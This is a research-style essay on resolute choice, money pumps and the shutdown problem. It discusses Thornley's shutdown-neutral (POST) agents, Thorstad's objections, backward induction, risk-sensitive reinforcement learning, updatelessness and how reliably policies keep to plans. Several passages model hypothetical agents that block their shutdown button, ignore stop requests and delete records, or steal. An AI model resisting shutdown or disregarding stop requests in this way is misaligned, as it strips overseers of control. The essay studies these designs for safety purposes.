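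An agent would avoid the conflict if it used the weaker rule discussed earlier and followed its plan unless it preferred not to. It would still keep B when a trader offered it A−, but it would drop its plan to resist shutdown as soon as it preferred not to resist. Developers who want a POST agent should therefore aim for this rule rather than general resoluteness.

### Stop requests in the middle of a plan

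Keeping to a plan can also be dangerous when the plan has nothing to do with the button. *Human Control* (2023) formally models shutdown as a series of steps. The system first makes a decision, which may influence whether a human asks it to stop. It then decides whether to obey, which affects whether it shuts down. The first decision can represent everything the system has done so far, so the model covers requests that arrive mid-task. The system solves the shutdown problem if the expected utility for the human is not negative.

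Suppose an agent has to copy a firm's records to a new server and then delete the originals. Finishing the job with a sound copy is worth 1 to the firm. One time in ten the copy is faulty, and an operator notices and asks the agent to stop. The firm loses 20 if the agent deletes the originals anyway, and neither gains nor loses if the agent stops.

| Plan | Sound copy (90%) | Faulty copy and a request to stop (10%) | Expected value to the firm |
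|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, then delete | 1 | −20 | −1.1 |
| Copy, then delete unless someone says stop | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

An agent that rigidly follows the first plan deletes the originals even after the operator tells it to stop. The second plan includes stopping on request, so an agent that follows it will stop. Resoluteness then helps the firm, because the agent stops even if by then it would rather finish.

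An agent whose plan has no such instruction may treat the request to stop as new information and reconsider its plan, as McClennen allows. But it will reconsider according to its preferences, so if it cares about completing deletions and not about the firm, it will carry on. An agent that foresaw the request may already have planned to ignore it. The instruction to stop has to be part of the plan that the agent ranks highest, and the agent's habit of keeping to plans can't ensure that.

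POST doesn't ensure obedience either. In Thornley's 2024 model, pressing the button shuts the agent down immediately, so it can't disobey. His 2025 paper suggests that shutdown could instead mean receiving a signal to shut itself down. On that definition, two runs have the same length if the signal arrives at the same time, whatever the agent does next. A POST agent can then prefer a run in which it ignores the signal and finishes deleting the records. Developers have to train the agent both to obey the signal and not to care when it comes.

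### When interference is free

Timestep Dominance and Neutrality+ rule out interfering with the button at a loss, but the agent might be able to interfere without losing anything. If the agent didn't lose 1 unit by choosing Block in the earlier example, Block would yield 1 given an early shutdown and 3 given a late one, the same as Leave. The agent would then have no preference between them and might block the button half the time.

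Thornley replies that resisting shutdown nearly always takes some time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals. Even a loss of 0.01 is enough to break a neutral agent's tie between Leave and Block. To deter an ordinary patient agent, the loss would have to exceed everything the agent hoped to gain by staying on, and *The Law of Stop* cites Thornley's question of whether people could always ensure this. Developers can also make resisting less attractive by training the agent to dislike it, and even a weak and patchy dislike would help. They can also promise to stop trading with agents caught resisting.

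This reply is convincing when a neutral agent spends extra effort to disable its button, but some cases need a different answer. In Thornley's essay, an agent builds a lemonade stand in the most profitable spot, which happens to be on top of the button. Moving the stand to allow shutdown would reduce its sales. Thornley points out that this agent isn't trying to stay on and would leave the button alone if it were somewhere else. If there were several independent ways to shut the agent down, it would be unlikely to block them all by accident.

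The 2025 paper discusses a more awkward case, in which the agent treats successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose it cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it expects 1 paperclip given an early shutdown and 3 given a late one. If it resists, it expects none given an early shutdown, but if it survives, it concludes that it is powerful enough to make 10. Under Neutrality+, resisting then scores 10 and allowing shutdown scores 4.

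Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put very little into resisting. In his example, a minimal attempt raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10% to only 10.01%. He also expects the agent to be less uncertain about its own power than about whether people will let it continue, so surviving without resisting would be better news. These replies suggest that successful resistance is less likely, but they depend on the agent's beliefs, which POST doesn't control.

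### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the theorem gives developers less reason to adopt such designs than it seems to. His main concern is whether people could stop an agent that was about to cause a catastrophe. They would ask it to stop, but the theorem concerns an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but prefers to drop it once he has told it to.

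A request to stop can change an agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will also mind ignoring it. Suppose stopping is worth 5 to an agent and carrying on is normally worth 9. If a request convinces the agent that carrying on has a 10% chance of a disaster worth −100, carrying on is worth only 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.9. The agent's top-ranked plan is therefore to carry on unless someone asks it to stop, even if its preferences are complete.

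Thornley would accept that an agent with these values might stop. He proposes POST in case developers fail to give the agent such values. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of always doing what we want without being so indifferent to us that it ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe. His dog doesn't always obey, but "he will not eat me". This seems right as a criticism of arguments that infer catastrophe directly from the theorem. It is less reassuring for a developer who can't check what an agent values and wants it to accept shutdown whatever its values are.

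Thorstad's other objection is that POST imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in return for safety. He describes a small grid in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend the game from two steps to five. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects both coins. An agent trained to choose randomly between lengths often stops early and misses a coin. The loss has no upper limit. If a short game offered 1 coin and a long one 100, an agent that chose each length half the time would average 50.5 coins instead of 100.

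He compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you haven't paid, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar argument about paying someone to protect your car, and replies that it fails because you would rather pay and have an intact windshield than save the money and have a smashed one. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run, so it isn't making a mistake about its own interests, but this doesn't help a user who wanted the 100 coins.

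Lengths in the grid are definite, and the loss takes a different form when they are uncertain. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ reliably invests rather than choosing randomly between investing and taking a dollar. It will also wait for a gap in the traffic before crossing a road, since being hit by a car disables it without counting as a shutdown. But it gives no weight to the risk that its own conduct will get it shut down. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 later if it is still running.

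| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1% chance, $1 | 99% chance, $101 | 100 |
| Steal | 99% chance, $2 | 1% chance, $102 | 3 |

Stealing brings in $1 more whichever of the two times shutdown happens, so the neutral agent steals, even though this leaves its user with an expected $3 instead of $100.

Thornley argues that this recklessness is unavoidable. Suppose the agent could instead spend $1 on disabling its button, which would reduce the chance of an early shutdown from 99% to 1%. The money and the chances of early shutdown would be the same for disabling the button as for working, and the same for leaving it alone as for stealing. So if the agent's preferences depend only on the money and the time of shutdown, and it would work in order to stay on, it would also disable its button.

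His remedy is to shut the agent down after it steals and retrain it to care about theft as well as money. If the theft now counts as $0 instead of $2, working is better by $1 for either time of shutdown, so the agent works. It still leaves the button alone, because leaving it alone involves no theft. Developers can repeat this for each kind of reckless behaviour they discover, and the safety tax should fall as they do. But unless they find a reckless act in testing, they discover it only after the agent has done it, so the remedy works best for harms that are tolerable once.

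## What the agent must know and compute

Resoluteness protects an agent from dominated plans only if the agent knows its decision tree and carries out a top-ranked plan. In the tree with the die, the agent must compare three plans. Most real tasks have far more plans, and an agent that violates independence can't use the method that lets other agents avoid comparing them all.

### Why working backwards fails

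That method is backward induction, which relies on Bellman's principle that, whatever happens first, the rest of the best plan must also be the best plan for the remaining problem. Jaffray notes that the principle is valid for agents that satisfy both dynamic consistency and separability. The resolute agent gives up separability, so it can't rely on the principle.

We can see why by changing what the agent with the die gets if E doesn't occur, which so far has been nothing. The table gives the value each plan has before the roll for three different prizes.

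| Prize if E doesn't occur | Take A after E | Keep B after E | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.58 | Keep B |
| $1 million | 1 | 0.88 | Take A |
| $3 million | 1.38 | 1.45 | Keep B |

After E, she has the same two options in every row, but the best choice depends on a prize she can no longer win. If she starts from the last offer and looks only at A and B, she can't tell which row she is in.

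LaValle and Wapman (1986) argued for the claim in their title, *Rolling Back Decision Trees Requires the Independence Axiom!* Hazen (1987), in *Does Rolling Back Decision Trees Really Require the Independence Axiom?*, replied that most backward analyses are perfectly proper without independence, and that the mistake is to turn the tree into a single choice among whole plans. Hazen's advice suits a sophisticated agent, but a resolute agent wants to choose the best whole plan and needs a method other than rolling back the tree to find it.

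### Counting the plans

Suppose a task has five stages, each with a choice between two actions followed by a chance event with two outcomes. Each stage multiplies the number of possible situations by four, so the tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 choice points. Backward induction visits each choice point once.

A plan needs instructions only for the choice points the agent may reach while following it. The plan fixes the agent's own actions, so only chance events affect which points it reaches. That leaves 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 reachable points. With two options at each, there are 2³¹ plans, or about 2.1 billion.

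A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about two seconds. With a sixth stage, backward induction visits 1,365 points, but there are 2⁶³ plans, which the same computer would need almost 300 years to check.

Some decision rules may allow faster methods than listing every plan, but not all do. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (2012) examines rules that use degrees of possibility instead of probabilities. For the rank-dependent ones, finding the best plan is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the tree grows.

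Incomplete preferences cause less trouble. Huntley and Troffaes give the exact conditions under which backward induction finds all the plans an agent would accept at the start, and completeness isn't one of them. The agent must not accept a plan whose continuation it would reject if it faced that continuation as a new problem. Petersen's rule for agents with incomplete preferences preserves this half of separability. Removing options the agent rejects must also not change which of the others it accepts.

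In the Precaution Money Pump, for example, a POST agent can work backwards by carrying a list of acceptable outcomes from one offer to the next. At the fourth offer, it keeps both A and B−. It drops B− at the third offer, where B is available, and then drops A−− and A− at the two earlier offers. This correctly leaves A and B.

Chance events can make this shortcut fail. In the managing-the-news example, an agent working backwards would rule out resisting after good news, even though its top-ranked plan includes doing so.

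### Jaffray's cooperating selves

Jaffray's 1998 method for resolute choice keeps some of the speed of backward induction. Like McClennen, he treats the agent as a series of selves, here one for each choice point. Each self judges its options without regard to the rest of the tree, but all of them want to avoid a dominated plan, and each will give up a limited amount to do so. The procedure has five steps:

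1. Assign a positive probability to every state of the world and find the plan with the highest expected gain by backward induction. Repeat this with many different sets of probabilities. They needn't match the agent's beliefs, because their only purpose is to produce plans that no other plan dominates.
2. Cut every action that belongs to none of these plans.
3. At the last choice points, let each self find the best continuation still available, and exclude any that is worse by more than a fixed tolerance.
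4. Move back one stage and repeat. A plan stays available only if every later self it might reach has accepted its part.
5. Let the first self choose its favourite among the plans that remain.

For the agent with the die, the first step produces the plans to keep B and to take A, but not the plan to pay the fee. At the last offer, the later self would lose 0.033 by keeping B. If its tolerance is at least that large, both plans remain, and the first self chooses to keep B. Otherwise, only the plan to take A remains. That plan isn't dominated, but before the roll the agent ranks it below paying the fee.

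Any plan the procedure selects is undominated, but it may select none if every candidate is unacceptable to some self. Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, suggests that generating more candidates might then help. The agent also isn't guaranteed to get its top-ranked plan, which may not be among the candidates, but it does much less computation. In the five-stage task, which has 2.1 billion plans, the first step requires 341,000 visits to choice points for a thousand sets of probabilities.

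The selves have to keep track of whole plans. Jaffray also considers a weaker arrangement in which they make only the cuts in step 2 and then choose in the sophisticated way. This stops them from falling for money pumps or paying to avoid information. But they may combine the start of one undominated plan with the end of another, and the combination can be dominated.

### Adding a summary of the past

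The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error. Standard methods look for a policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. Such a policy is enough to maximise the expected total reward, but it is often not enough for an agent that is cautious about the total.

Suppose an agent wants the highest average result in the worst 75% of cases, a kind of measure called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). The agent first receives either 0 or 4 coins, with equal probability. It can then take 2 more for certain, or gamble on an even chance of 5 more or none.

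| With 0 coins | With 4 coins | Possible totals | Average of the worst 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 2 (½), 6 (½) | 3.33 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0, 4, 5, 9 (¼ each) | 3.00 |
| Safe | Gamble | 2 (½), 4 (¼), 9 (¼) | 2.67 |
| **Gamble** | **Safe** | 0 (¼), 5 (¼), 6 (½) | **3.67** |

The best plan is to gamble when behind and play safe when ahead. An agent that can't see how many coins it already has gets at most 3.33, even if it randomizes. Similarly, in a seven-state example from *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026), every policy that ignores history has a CVaR of 0.5, while a policy that considers an earlier state does better.

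The remedy is to add the running total to the state and to score results against a threshold. If Z is the final total and τ the fraction of cases that count (here 0.75), then

CVaR(Z) = max over b of { b + E[min(Z − b, 0)] / τ }.

For a fixed threshold b, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below b. This is an expected-utility problem, so it can solve it by working backwards from the final choices. It repeats this for different thresholds and keeps the best result. In the example the best threshold is 6. With 0 coins the agent can't exceed 6 whichever option it chooses, so it takes the gamble, which pays more on average. With 4 coins it can reach 6 for certain and gains nothing by exceeding it.

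Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the running total the agent's stock and trace the method to a 2011 paper by Bäuerle and Ott. They also prove that step-by-step methods can fail unless a policy that is at least as good as another from every starting point remains at least as good when chance picks the starting point. This condition closely resembles independence. CVaR violates it in the coin example, because playing safe with 0 coins is better when judged alone (2 against 1.67) but makes the whole plan worse. The expected shortfall below a fixed threshold satisfies the condition. The agent therefore violates independence only in choosing the threshold, which it does once, at the start.

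Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show that even an expected-utility maximiser may have to consult its whole past if it cares about whole histories, unless its preferences satisfy a further axiom of memorylessness. But such an agent needs to remember only what happened. In the coin example, that includes the running total but not the threshold, which carries information about what might have happened instead.

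*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) applies this device to a broader family of risk measures, and *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies it to rewards inferred from unreliable human judgments. The right summary depends on the agent's objective. According to *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an agent that maximises CVaR can track its accumulated rewards, but one that maximises the result it will exceed with a given probability has to track a level of risk.

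For rank-dependent agents, a function takes the place of the threshold. In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) study weighted averages of CVaRs at different percentages. The agent with the die follows a rule of this form if we measure her results in utility. Her rule weights the very worst results at about twice their probability and the very best at about half. Moghimi and Ku consider a full search over such functions impractical, so their algorithm finds the best policy for one function, uses the results to choose a better function, and repeats. The score never falls between rounds, but the algorithm may stop short of the best plan.

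They compared their agents with step-by-step agents, which apply the risk measure afresh at every step, as a separable agent would. When agents were trained on the average of the worst half of results in a simulated trading task, that average was 0.27 with their method and 0.14 for the step-by-step agents. When agents were trained on the worst fifth instead, the step-by-step agents did slightly better, at −0.17 against −0.21, so the theoretical advantage doesn't always hold when training is approximate.

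Moghimi and Ku also calculate how such an agent's attitude to risk seems to change. In one example, the agent starts out giving most weight to the worst 40% of results. After one event it acts as though it cared about the worst 50%, and after another, the worst 25%. An observer who started watching partway through would misjudge its original preferences.

Other researchers give the agent different preferences. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) uses risk measures that are applied separately at each stage and combined backwards from the last, so the agent never prefers to depart from its plan. With CVaR at each stage, the agent with the coins would always play safe and get 3.33. Backward induction works again, but only because the agent no longer has the preference that caused the difficulty.

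### When the plan begins

A resolute agent follows the ranking it had when it planned, so the result depends on when it planned. Suppose that before the agent with the die met the trader, a fair coin toss determined whether she would meet him or receive $1 million instead. The coin landed heads, so she met him. The table leaves out the plan to pay the fee.

| When she plans | Take A after E | Keep B after E | Her plan |
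|---|---|---|---|
| Before the coin toss | 0.714 | 0.673 | Take A |
| After the toss, before the roll | 0.50 | 0.58 | Keep B |
| After E | 1 | 0.967 | Take A |

The agent avoids plans that are dominated from its starting point onward, whichever starting point it uses, so this guarantee gives it no reason to prefer one starting point to another.

The starting point can matter even without chance events. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, describe an agent that prefers $1 now to $1.10 a step later, but prefers the $1.10 if both payments are a year away. If it plans afresh when the year is up, it takes the $1. Their method adds the stock and the time to the state, so the agent keeps its original ranking and waits for the $1.10. The method needs a known final date. For tasks without one, they have the agent follow its original preferences up to a chosen horizon and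 then maximise expected reward with ordinary discounting.

In his 1999 paper, Jaffray imagines the selves holding a conference at the start, where each self is the part of the agent's present mind that looks after a later choice point. An artificial agent may not have been present for this planning, since its operators might restart it halfway through a job or hand the job to a new copy. A copy that starts at the last offer without a plan will take A.

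Telling the new copy how much its predecessor had earned may not be enough. If the predecessor had earned 0 coins, a new copy that ranks its options by CVaR plays safe, although the original plan was to gamble. It would play safe with 4 coins too, because adding the same amount to every result doesn't change the ranking. The operators also have to tell it the threshold of 6.

A wrong summary of the agent's past can be worse than no summary. Pires and colleagues describe an agent that aims for a final stock of zero apples, so it collects exactly three if its stock starts at −3. If someone restarts it after two apples and resets the stock to −3, it will collect three more, for a total of five.

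### Options nobody foresaw

The summary that works for a known tree can also fail when a new option appears. Suppose the agent has 4 coins and is unexpectedly offered 10 more for certain. Its old threshold counts a total of 14 as no better than 6, so it has no reason to accept. If it had foreseen the offer, it would have planned to accept, and its average over the worst 75% of cases would have been 6.33 instead of 3.67.

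To handle the offer properly, the agent has to choose its threshold again, which requires knowing what it would have got if the first coin had landed the other way. It must therefore keep its record of the tree after working out a threshold. Even a complete record doesn't let it revise choices it has already made. An agent with preferential gaps has a similar problem, and Petersen's result protects only some of its gaps as new options appear.

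New information about probabilities can also justify a new plan. Suppose the agent with the die learns after E that B has only a 40% chance of winning, a possibility her plan didn't cover. If she had known this before the roll, she would have valued the plan to keep B at 0.45 and the plan to take A at 0.50. She can therefore switch to A and still be resolute in McClennen's sense.

### Updatelessness

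Some AI alignment researchers discuss a more radical idea, the updateless agent. It follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything, using the probabilities it had then, even if it never made a plan.

A standard example is a game with a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, a stranger asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $1,000 only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450. McClennen's agent pays on heads if it knew about the game and made a plan beforehand. If it first hears of the game after the coin has landed heads, it has no plan to follow, so it keeps its money. The updateless agent pays on heads whether or not it knew about the game beforehand.

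An updateless agent always goes back to its earliest beliefs, which seems to settle when its plan begins. In a discussion of the essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, its author concedes that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that only wants to maximise expected value according to a fixed set of initial beliefs. But initial beliefs can be badly wrong, and an agent that learns can correct them. The author expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they stay stuck with their early beliefs and partly because they coordinate badly with one another.

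The second problem appears when two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does will swerve if the other has committed to going straight. Each therefore has a reason to commit before learning anything about the other, but if both do, they crash.

An updateless agent could try to avoid this by ignoring some facts and learning from others. But it would have to decide which facts to ignore, and if it examines them first, they may already influence its decision. A supporter might reply that the agent's initial beliefs can include the possibility that they are wrong. A comment under the title *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* accepts that this helps, but argues that such beliefs stop helping long before the agent knows enough to commit permanently to anything.

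This objection also applies, less severely, to McClennen's agent. A plan made earlier covers more of the tree, but the agent usually knows less about the tree then. Making the plan at the start of a task, once the agent has its instructions, may be a reasonable compromise, though the theory doesn't single out that point.

The choice can also affect shutdown. In the managing-the-news example, the plan to resist after good news ranks highest only when plans are compared from a point before the news. If developers first switched on a POST agent after the good news, it would allow shutdown if it followed McClennen's approach, because it would have no earlier plan to carry out, but it would resist if it were updateless.

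## How reliably must a policy keep to its plan?

The guarantee against dominated plans assumes that a resolute agent always carries out its plan. A trained policy, the learned rule an AI system uses to choose its actions, may do so only most of the time. Its *deviation rate*, e, is the probability that it departs from its plan at a given choice point.

### A lapse at the last offer

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a policy has the same preferences as the agent with the die. It plans to refuse to pay the trader's fee and, if E occurs, to keep B, the even chance of $3 million. But at the last offer it takes A, the sure $1 million, with probability e. These lapses are random and independent of both the die and whether B would win. The policy knows e and weighs the risk of a lapse like any other risk.

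If the policy refuses the fee, it gets $3 million with probability (1 − e)/3, and at least $1 million with probability (1 + e)/3. As before, w(p) = p/(2 − p), and nothing, $1 million and $3 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2.9. Refusing is therefore worth

w((1 + e)/3) × 1 + w((1 − e)/3) × 1.9 = (1 + e)/(5 − e) + 1.9(1 − e)/(5 + e).

| Deviation rate | Value of refusing | If the fee is 0.03 | If the fee is 0.01 |
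|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.580 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1% | 0.578 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 10% | 0.560 | Refuse | **Pay** |
| 20% | 0.542 | **Pay** | **Pay** |
| 80% | 0.494 | **Pay** | **Pay** |
| 100% | 0.500 | **Pay** | **Pay** |

Paying a fee of 0.03 is worth 0.55. Setting the formula equal to 0.55 gives 3.45e² − 5.4e + 0.75 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is e ≈ 0.154. The policy should pay if it lapses more than about 15.4% of the time. With a fee of 0.01, the threshold is about 4.8%.

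A smaller fee requires a more reliable policy, because refusing gains the policy only the fee it saves. When e is small, the policy loses about 0.002 for each percentage point of deviation, so a saving of 0.01 covers fewer than five percentage points.

A policy with any deviation rate above zero should therefore pay a small enough fee, so a trader can always get something from it, but not much if it is nearly reliable. At a deviation rate of 1%, the policy would pay at most 0.002 (roughly $2,000), compared with up to 0.08 (roughly $80,000) for a sophisticated agent that is certain to take A.

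Partial resoluteness can also be worse than none. If the policy lapses 80% of the time, refusing is worth less to it than if it always took A, because its unpredictability adds risk and it is risk-averse. With these numbers, this is true of any policy that lapses more than about 59% but less than 100% of the time.

### When the policy misjudges itself

Rabinowicz's wise chooser adopts only plans it expects to carry out, so it depends on an accurate estimate of its own reliability. Suppose the fee is 0.03, and the policy believes it lapses 5% of the time when the true rate is 30%. It refuses to pay because it thinks refusing is worth 0.57, but refusing is actually worth 0.53 and paying is worth 0.55. The policy has made a mistake by its own ranking, but it hasn't taken a loss in every state, because it has saved the fee if E doesn't occur.

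A policy that underestimates its own reliability can take such a loss. Suppose it would never lapse but estimates that it lapses 20% of the time. It then pays the fee and ends up 0.03 worse off in every state than if its estimate had been correct.

This second mistake is also harder to detect from the policy's own behavior. A policy that always pays never reaches the last offer, so it produces no evidence that it would have kept B. An overconfident policy, by contrast, produces evidence of its unreliability each time it lapses. Developers can correct both mistakes by starting copies of the policy at the last offer, with the plan already in place, and counting how often they take A.

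### Many steps

If a policy carries out each step correctly with probability 0.99, and its mistakes are independent, it completes a 100-step plan without a mistake with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In general, a policy with accuracy p per step can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of having made no mistakes falls to s (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*). That chance falls to one half after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, and after about 693 steps at 99.9%.

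An agent doesn't always have to follow its plan perfectly. In the earlier example of the firm's records, an agent that copies a file badly can copy it again if it notices before deleting the original. A slip is harmless if the agent can still reverse it or if nothing later depends on it, but otherwise it undoes the plan.

How bad a slip is also depends on the agent's preferences. If the agent with the die slips at the last offer, it ends up with $1 million, which isn't a dominated result. But if a POST agent swaps a long run with 10 coins for a short run, then slips and accepts a long run with 9 coins, it ends up one coin poorer than it started.

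A slip may also take the agent to a choice point that its plan doesn't cover. In the earlier five-stage task, a plan covers only 31 of the 341 choice points, and the agent would need instructions for all of them to be prepared for every possible slip.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use a simple model to show how much correcting errors matters. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of causing irreversible failure. If the agent never corrects its errors, it has about a 10% chance of avoiding irreversible failure for 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of correcting an existing error at each step, the chance of avoiding irreversible failure rises to about 60%.

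They chose these numbers for illustration, but they also examined 95 failed runs by real multi-agent systems, using a language model to annotate them. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. We can't estimate from this sample how often agents recover, because it leaves out the runs that succeeded.

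### Does the risk stay constant?

The 37% figure is based on the assumption that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. At each turn, a model received a word, looked up its value in a list, and added that value to a running total. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't show this effect, although they could see the same wrong answers. Models without this training still did, even when prompted to reason step by step. The problem may therefore be less serious for current reasoning agents, though adding numbers is much simpler than most of their work.

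Evidence from longer tasks is harder to interpret. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent runs the same risk of failure in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. He later concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

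Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't settle whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose the risk is constant within each task but higher in some tasks than in others. The agent will usually fail the riskier tasks early, so the average risk among the tasks still in progress will fall even though no single task gets less risky. Zhao therefore examines how often two runs of the same task both succeed. For five frontier models in one dataset, the results count against a constant or falling risk, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In a later dataset, the answer depends on how the evaluators obtained the human completion times.

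A developer can't safely extrapolate from a short test to a long task by raising one success rate to a power. That calculation assumes errors are independent, which *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law. The survey describes agents in a simulated vending business that usually do well but sometimes fall into loops from which they rarely recover.

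### Three different faults

Policies with the same deviation rate can differ in important ways. People might call a policy "approximately coherent" if it deviates at random, if its choices change with the wording of an offer, or if it consistently favors the option that looks better locally. These faults need different remedies, and a trader can search for offers that trigger the last two.

Random slips are the least specific to resolute choice. At a slip rate of 1%, a policy that receives 100 offers to pay a coin for nothing will lose one coin on average, even if it otherwise maximises expected utility. Gustafsson mentions probabilistic pumps like this, where the trader gets the money only some of the time but risks nothing. The trader can repeat the offer but can't choose when the policy slips.

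A policy's sensitivity to wording gives the trader more control over when it lapses. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models two descriptions of the same voting problem. The models chose one option in 4.3% of trials under the first description and 68.8% under the second. According to *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), reasoning models are less sensitive to such changes than conversational ones. But even a policy that rarely lapses on average is unreliable against a trader who can find a wording that usually makes it lapse.

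He may not have to search by hand. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained a small network to find sets of bets on which a language model would lose money whatever the truth. The network's inputs were the model's probabilities and simple features of the wording, with no indication of which sets would work. It learned to put about 75% of its budget on sets that did, up from about half.

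A consistent tendency to choose the locally better option is the most serious fault for a resolute agent, because it makes the agent deviate at exactly the steps where it needs its plan. Suppose that in 99 out of 100 steps the planned action also looks best on its own. A policy that always takes the locally better option will then follow the plan 99% of the time, even though it is not resolute at all. At the last offer, it takes A every time. If its local preferences form a cycle, a trader could systematically extract wealth from the person the model acts for, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out.

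The same pull can appear when a policy loses its plan. *The Horizon Gap* describes how an agent that compresses its record of a long task can silently drop safety constraints it received at the start. A plan to turn down a tempting offer is easy to lose this way, because it doesn't affect anything the agent does until the offer arrives.

One way to tell the faults apart is to run the policy several times before it acts and follow the majority. The rates below are invented for illustration, and the runs are independent:

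| Fault | Wording of the last offer | One run takes A | Majority of five takes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Any | 10% | 0.9% |
| Sensitivity to wording | Familiar | 2% | Less than 0.01% |
| Sensitivity to wording | Chosen by the trader | 60% | **68%** |
| Pull towards A | Any | 90% | **99%** |

Voting reduces the rate of random slips to well below 4.8%, the rate at which the policy should start paying a fee of 0.01. It makes the other two faults worse in the cases that matter, because anything the policy already does more than half the time becomes more frequent under voting.

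Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, similarly divide models' errors into *bias*, a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and *variance*, inconsistency between repeated runs. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Combining several runs reduced that share.

This is mildly encouraging for plan-keeping, since voting can reduce variance. But a larger share of variance doesn't mean less bias. Their tasks also didn't set a plan against a locally better option, so a policy could do well on them and still take A whenever E occurs.

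### Measuring incoherence by degrees

Well-developed methods exist for measuring how far an agent's probabilities are from coherence. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, and treats these as fair prices for tickets that pay $1 if the event happens. A trader can sell it half a ticket on each for 60 cents in total. Exactly one half-ticket pays out, so the agent gets back 50 cents and loses 10 cents whatever the weather.

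Ten cents is also the agent's distance from coherence. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and each of its own is off by 0.1. Dragonevskiy gives a short proof that this always holds. If Q is the agent's set of probabilities and the trader's stakes add up to at most one ticket, then

**largest guaranteed loss = smallest possible value, over all coherent sets P, of the largest gap between P and Q.**

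He credits the result to earlier work by Mark Schervish and colleagues and by Glauber De Bona and Marcelo Finger. The stakes need a limit because a trader could otherwise make the loss as large as he liked by multiplying every bet, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes.

The kind of limit determines how to measure distance. If the trader can sell one full ticket on each event, the agent loses 20 cents, the sum of the two gaps. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) states this version, which De Bona and Finger proved. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) considers a wider family of distances and gives conditions under which exactly one coherent set is nearest, but the choice of distance remains open.

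These measures can also cover differences in wording. If an agent gives a claim probability 0.6 in one format and 0.4 in another, a trader can sell it a $1 ticket on the claim at the first price, buy one back at the second, and keep 20 cents. Dragonevskiy proves that ordinary training on text can produce such gaps even in a model that predicts the text perfectly. If two groups of authors disagree about a claim and write in different styles, such a model will change its answer with the style of the question, and more data of the same kind won't remove the gap.

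*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to plans because it compares a model's current predictions with those it expects to make, on average, after seeing new data. If D is the distance between the two, a trader can extract at most a fraction D/(1 + D) of the model's wealth as a sure loss, or 20% when D is 0.25. The paper also defines a model as *action coherent* if removing the mismatch wouldn't change its choice of action. A model with inconsistent predictions can still meet this definition if the inconsistency is small enough, or similar enough across the options.

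But all these measures start from the agent's probabilities. The agent with the die knows the chances and updates them correctly after the roll, so she would score zero on each measure whether she keeps B or pays the fee. Her vulnerability depends on how she weighs the probabilities and whether she keeps to her plan.

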